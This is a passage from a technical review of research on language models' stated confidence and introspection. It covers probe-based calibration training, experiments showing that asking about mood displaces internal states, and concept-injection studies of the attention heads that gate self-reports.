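Training on probe scores cut the ECE on new collections from 0.542 to 0.113 and raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783, close to the probe's 0.795. The same training without the replaced numbers changed little (second row), so the replaced numbers caused the improvement. Correcting a shift would not by itself raise AUROC, so the trained model must use different or better information when it writes its number. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the trained model's AUROC was 0.854, almost equal to the probe's 0.857.

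One might object that the trained model is not the one whose hidden states the probe had read. Xi and colleagues therefore also started from the reasoning model itself. This version reached an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.774 on the new collections, nearly as good. It also got the same share of TriviaQA questions right as the original, which makes its Brier score of 0.096 easy to compare with the probe's 0.081. The rough calculation used earlier for the margin gives an error of

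√(0.229² + 0.015) ≈ 0.26

in the pass rate and a margin of about 0.43. The margin was 0.52 before training and 0.38 for the probe, so training removed roughly two-thirds of the difference. For the version trained from the base model the margin is about 0.41, but that model answers slightly more questions correctly, so the comparison is less exact.

Stated confidence also improves on questions near the boundary. Among TriviaQA questions grouped by the original stated confidence, the average stated confidence had risen by only about 0.04 as the pass rate went from 0.5 to 0.8. After training from the base model, it rises by about 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.81, nearly as much as the probe's reading. In the two-stage model, this means training has increased the slope *b*. Some noise remains, since averaging the trained model's confidence over eight attempts that gave the same answer lowered the Brier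 score from 0.089 to 0.076 on a fixed set of questions.

Probe scores make better labels than pass rates, even though the pass rate over many attempts is the more accurate estimate of what the model can do. To find out why, Xi and colleagues made hybrid labels. Labels that ranked the training answers as the probe did but took their values from the pass rates gave an ECE of 0.145 on the new collections. Labels that combined the pass-rate ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233, no better than pass rates alone. The ranking mattered, probably because the probe ranks answers by something present in the hidden state, which the model can learn to report. If the hidden states do not reflect a difference in pass rate, the model can only memorize it, which does not help on new questions.

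But little of this advantage of the probe's ranking comes from half-known questions. Questions that the models almost never answered correctly accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score between training on pass rates and training on the first kind of hybrid label. The trained model also inherits the probe's tendency to remain confident when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

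### A failed attempt and its repair

Training can easily go wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried to improve the reports of a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, following a preregistered plan. The model gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while linear probes reached between 0.62 and 0.84. The training labels came from ten attempts at each of 2,000 questions and ranged from 5% if all ten were wrong to 95% if all ten were right.

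Under the plan, the training set included only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all labeled 95%. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509, and the share of right answers fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The model had learned to write 95 because it had seen almost no examples of when to be unsure.

After seeing the failure, Cacioli decided to train on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control that shuffled the labels among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so learning the format of the report cannot explain the gain. The share of right answers was still down, at 49.7%.

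This success is weaker than that of Xi and colleagues on the second margin. The repaired model used almost only two numbers, 5 and 95, and it was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5 and 77.1% of those it rated 95. Such ratings can separate known from unknown questions without marking any question as near the boundary. The model's ranking of answers appeared to get worse on questions it got right in four to seven of ten attempts, though there were few such questions. More than 84% of the training questions had been at one extreme or the other, so the model had little training on those in between.

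### A habit of reporting

Training brought stated confidence close to the probe, so putting confidence into words does not add a fixed amount of error. A scale from 1 to 100 is fine enough to express nearly everything the probe measures, and a model can learn to use it that way. The second margin in untrained reports therefore comes partly from how models habitually report confidence. Xi and colleagues point out that the usual training of reasoning models rewards right answers but does not directly reward calibration. Kumaran suggests that it may also reward expressions of confidence that regulate caution and style, whether or not they match the facts. Such training does little to teach a model to report its chance of being right precisely.

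Training may have built a new route from the hidden state to the stated number, so the untrained model could not necessarily have given a more accurate number, even if its way of answering is called a habit. When a person asks an ordinary model how sure it is, the number still comes from the original, less exact route.

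## Experiments on whether asking changes the state

Asking a language model for a confidence number could change the internal signal before the model reports it. The number might then be accurate for the moment of answering but wrong for the moment before the question, which is the one we wanted to measure. Similarly, a person woken by the question "Are you asleep?" can truthfully answer no, even though they were asleep until someone asked.

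This error is easy to add to the two-stage model. Let *s* be the signal before the request and *s′* the signal at the moment of answering:

*s′* = *d* + *s* + *e*₃

The displacement *d* is the same every time, while *e*₃, with a standard deviation of σ₃, varies from one factual question to the next. The report now depends on *s′*. A reader who has graded examples can remove *d* along with any other shift, so even a large *d* does no lasting harm. The margin for the report is then

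1.645 · √(σ₁² + σ₃² + σ₂²/*b*²)

With σ₃ = 1, the margin in the worked example grows from 2.33 to 2.85.

Like readout noise, *e*₃ widens the margin, but averaging does not remove it. A network computes the same hidden states whenever it receives the same text, so *e*₃ is the same on every run. In the example, averaging many reports would reduce the margin only to 2.33, which is still above the signal's 1.64. A probe that reads the hidden state after the request cannot detect *e*₃, because the error then affects both the probe and the report. Kale's probes read the state at the end of the request for confidence, so that comparison could not have detected this error.

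However, the request does not overwrite the earlier hidden states, and the network can use them when it generates its answer. How much the request reduces the accuracy of the self-report depends on how much information the network retrieves from those states.

### Mood ratings before and after a question

In *Don't Ask*, Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi tested whether asking a model about its state changes that state by reading probes before and after the question. They studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and four mood-like states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was right now. They did this in a copy of the conversation,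 so later turns contained no trace of the question. To avoid the noise of sampling a single digit, they averaged all ten, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

To build the happiness probe, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy and again under instructions to be sad. The probe's direction came from the difference between the average hidden states in the two conditions. They built the other three probes the same way.

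Asking the model for a rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value after the user's ordinary next message. But a question about the length of the previous response, which doesn't mention mood, moved it just as far. All the questions used the same template, which told the model to write only a number. Much of the shift may therefore come from preparing to write a digit instead of a sentence.

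The 3.1 mostly measures *d*, the part that a reader can correct. The scores also lost most of their order, which is evidence that *e*₃ is large. Probe scores at the starts of two consecutive ordinary responses had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation was only 0.12 between the start of a rating and the start of the ordinary response that would have come in its place.

The ratings also followed the probe much more closely after the question than before it. Martorell and Bianchi examined 32 pairs of a model and a mood. Before the question, 13 pairs showed a significant positive link, and in those pairs the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating. After the question, 19 pairs showed such a link, and in those the probe explained 13.6%. The table averages over all 32 pairs so that the before and after values cover the same pairs. The strength of the link is how many standard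 deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one standard deviation.

| Where the probe reads | Strength of the link, by mood | Variance explained, all 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Previous response, before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 | 1.0% |
| Start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 | 8.4% |
| Start of the next ordinary response | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.5% |

Some of the increase after the question is unsurprising, because the model computes its rating from the same hidden state that the probe reads at that point. The probe may therefore partly detect the number the model is about to write. Even after the question, more than 90% of the variance remains unexplained.

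Asking the model about its past state did not solve the problem. When Martorell and Bianchi asked how it had felt while writing its last response, the link between its answer and the earlier probe score rose by at most 0.05 and never exceeded 0.11. Over the ten turns, the model's ratings of its wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for all three fell.

### Steering and the wrong mood

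To find out whether the models use the probed direction to produce their ratings, the researchers steered along it. This changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the mood. In two pairs the rating moved the opposite way. As a control, the researchers also tried 20 random directions of the same length in two of the models. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of eight cases.

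One experiment on LLaMA 3B varied when the steering happened. Steering only the conversation before the question moved the focus rating by 0.81 points. It moved the ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity by 0.04 points or less, although steering the last response alone moved that response's probe scores by at least nine standard deviations. Steering from the question onward produced between 68% and 104% of the effect of steering throughout. So for three of the four moods, the model seems to retrieve almost nothing about its earlier state along these directions.

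The ratings were also rarely specific to the mood the question asked about. A rating was most strongly linked to the probe for the same mood in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and randomly reassigning the probes would give about 8. In LLaMA 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. In the two-stage model, this is a wrong target as well as a displacement. Larger models did no better on the link with the earlier state or the match between rating and probe.

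Bad probes could explain these results, so Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes in several ways. They steered responses toward opposite moods and asked another model which of the two sounded, for example, happier. It chose correctly between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and mood. When they told the models to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, and did the same for the other moods, the probe scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 pairs, and significantly in 31. The probes also worked at single tokens in most cases, so the contrast in the table isn't due only to comparing one token with an average over many. These checks support using the probes to measure the mood a response expresses, but they don't establish that the model has a mood apart from what it writes.

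### Planting a state to be reported

Researchers who lack independent access to a model's internal state can plant a state themselves, as Lindsey did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey obtained a vector for a concept such as "dust" by recording the model's hidden state when asked about dust and subtracting the average for other words. Adding this vector to the hidden states during a different conversation plants the concept without changing the text. The researcher can then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought.

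Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must also be internal, so a model can't infer its state from its own earlier output. A model that lowers its stated confidence because it has just written "maybe" would fail this test, even if the new figure were accurate. Finally, the model must have recognized the state before reporting it. If a model has been given a tendency to say "love" and completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the report is correct, but the model may not have recognized anything before producing the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last criterion.

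Models often fail to report weak injections, and they miss some concepts at strengths where they report others. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found components that may explain such misses. They gave three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labeling the positions, the models named the right one in 44% to 66% of trials with an injected concept, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. When no concept was injected, they wrongly named a position in 11% to 37% of trials.

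The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call gate heads, influences whether the model reports a position. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which position it names. The researchers tested this by replacing the heads' output in one run with their output from another. The table shows how often each model answered "none".

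| Run | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept planted, heads unchanged | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| Concept planted, gate output from a run without one | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| The same, with router output from a run with a planted concept | 76% | 54% | 74% |
| No concept planted | 89% | 63% | 88% |

The models usually denied that anything had happened when the gate heads were reset, even when the router heads supplied a location (third row). When the gate heads instead received output from a run with a planted concept, the models falsely named a position in 42% to 69% of runs with nothing planted. When the two groups of heads received output from runs with different planted positions, the models named the router's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's in 3% to 5%. The two groups' roles overlap somewhat, since changing the router heads also affected how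 often the models reported anything.

### A gate as a second threshold

A similar gate on reports of confidence would give a model a second threshold. Suppose the boundary between knowing and not knowing an answer is at 0, but the model reports knowing unless its internal signal falls below −1. With σ₁ = 1 and no readout noise, the report is right at least 95% of the time only for questions at least 2.64 below the boundary or 0.64 above it. Someone reading the signal directly would need a distance of 1.64 on either side for the same accuracy.

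The reader could correct the overconfident shift in the two-stage model but cannot correct this error, because the model gives the same report for every signal above −1. A probe could still separate a signal of −0.5 from one of 3. The information would be in the hidden states but fail to reach the report, as happened with the router's location when the gate heads were reset.

The threshold might also vary with the subject. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located badly. The main change in the gate heads' input was similar in size for both kinds, differing by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2, but the heads responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly for the well-located concepts. Random vectors of the same length produced no more reports than planting nothing, so whether a model reports a change depends partly on the kind of change.

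Confidence may not work like this. The planted vectors were three to six times as long as the hidden states they were added to, whereas the difference between a question a model gets right 40% of the time and one it gets right 60% of the time is small. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, and told each model that someone might have tampered with it. Finally, a stated confidence from 1 to 100 can vary by degrees, so a gate would do less damage to it than to a yes-or-no report.

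### What researchers have tested on confidence

A test on confidence found much smaller effects than the one on mood. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models classification questions with and without a request to rate their confidence. Dropping the request left accuracy unchanged. In instruction-tuned models, the average probability of the chosen answer was 0.875 with the request and 0.881 without it, which is not a significant difference. In base models, which have had no such tuning, it was 0.569 or 0.596 with the request, depending on the wording, and 0.617 without it. The difference between the two wordings was about as large as the difference between the 0.596 wording and no request.

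This is reassuring about the answer, but it doesn't show what happens to the confidence signal. Zhang and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer options and did not probe the hidden states. Their models also read the request before answering, whereas the rating question about moods came after the moods had been expressed. Asking in advance can have its own effects, as Miao and Ungar found when they asked models to solve a problem and rate their confidence in one prompt.

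Zhang and colleagues also found that irrelevant text can affect a model's stated confidence. In three models, they put praise, criticism or a sentence about talking to a toaster before the task. All three raised the average stated confidence, from 8.4 out of 10 to between 8.6 and 8.8. The correlation between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. An instruction to make the rating match the model's internal probabilities had no significant effect.

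The best reason to expect asking to displace confidence less than mood is a contrast between two experiments. When Gemma 3 27B stated its confidence, a signal from before the request carried through to the number it gave. Steering LLaMA 3B before the question, however, hardly changed most of its mood ratings. The experiments used different models and methods, so the difference in results may not be entirely due to the difference between confidence and mood.

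Whether a shift in the model's internal state causes error also depends on what the confidence is supposed to estimate. Asking for confidence after the model has answered cannot change whether that answer is right, or how often the model would succeed if it tried again. A shift makes estimates of these worse only if the network loses useful information, and working on the question further might even add some. If the confidence is supposed to estimate the model's internal confidence when it answered, any uncorrected shift is an error.

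Zhang and colleagues' findings and the Gemma experiments are about confidence. The displaced mood scores and the gate heads are analogies. They suggest errors to look for in confidence reports but don't establish that those errors occur there. To check for displacement, a researcher could fit one confidence probe just after the answer and another just after a follow-up request, then compare how well each predicts the pass rate and the stated number.
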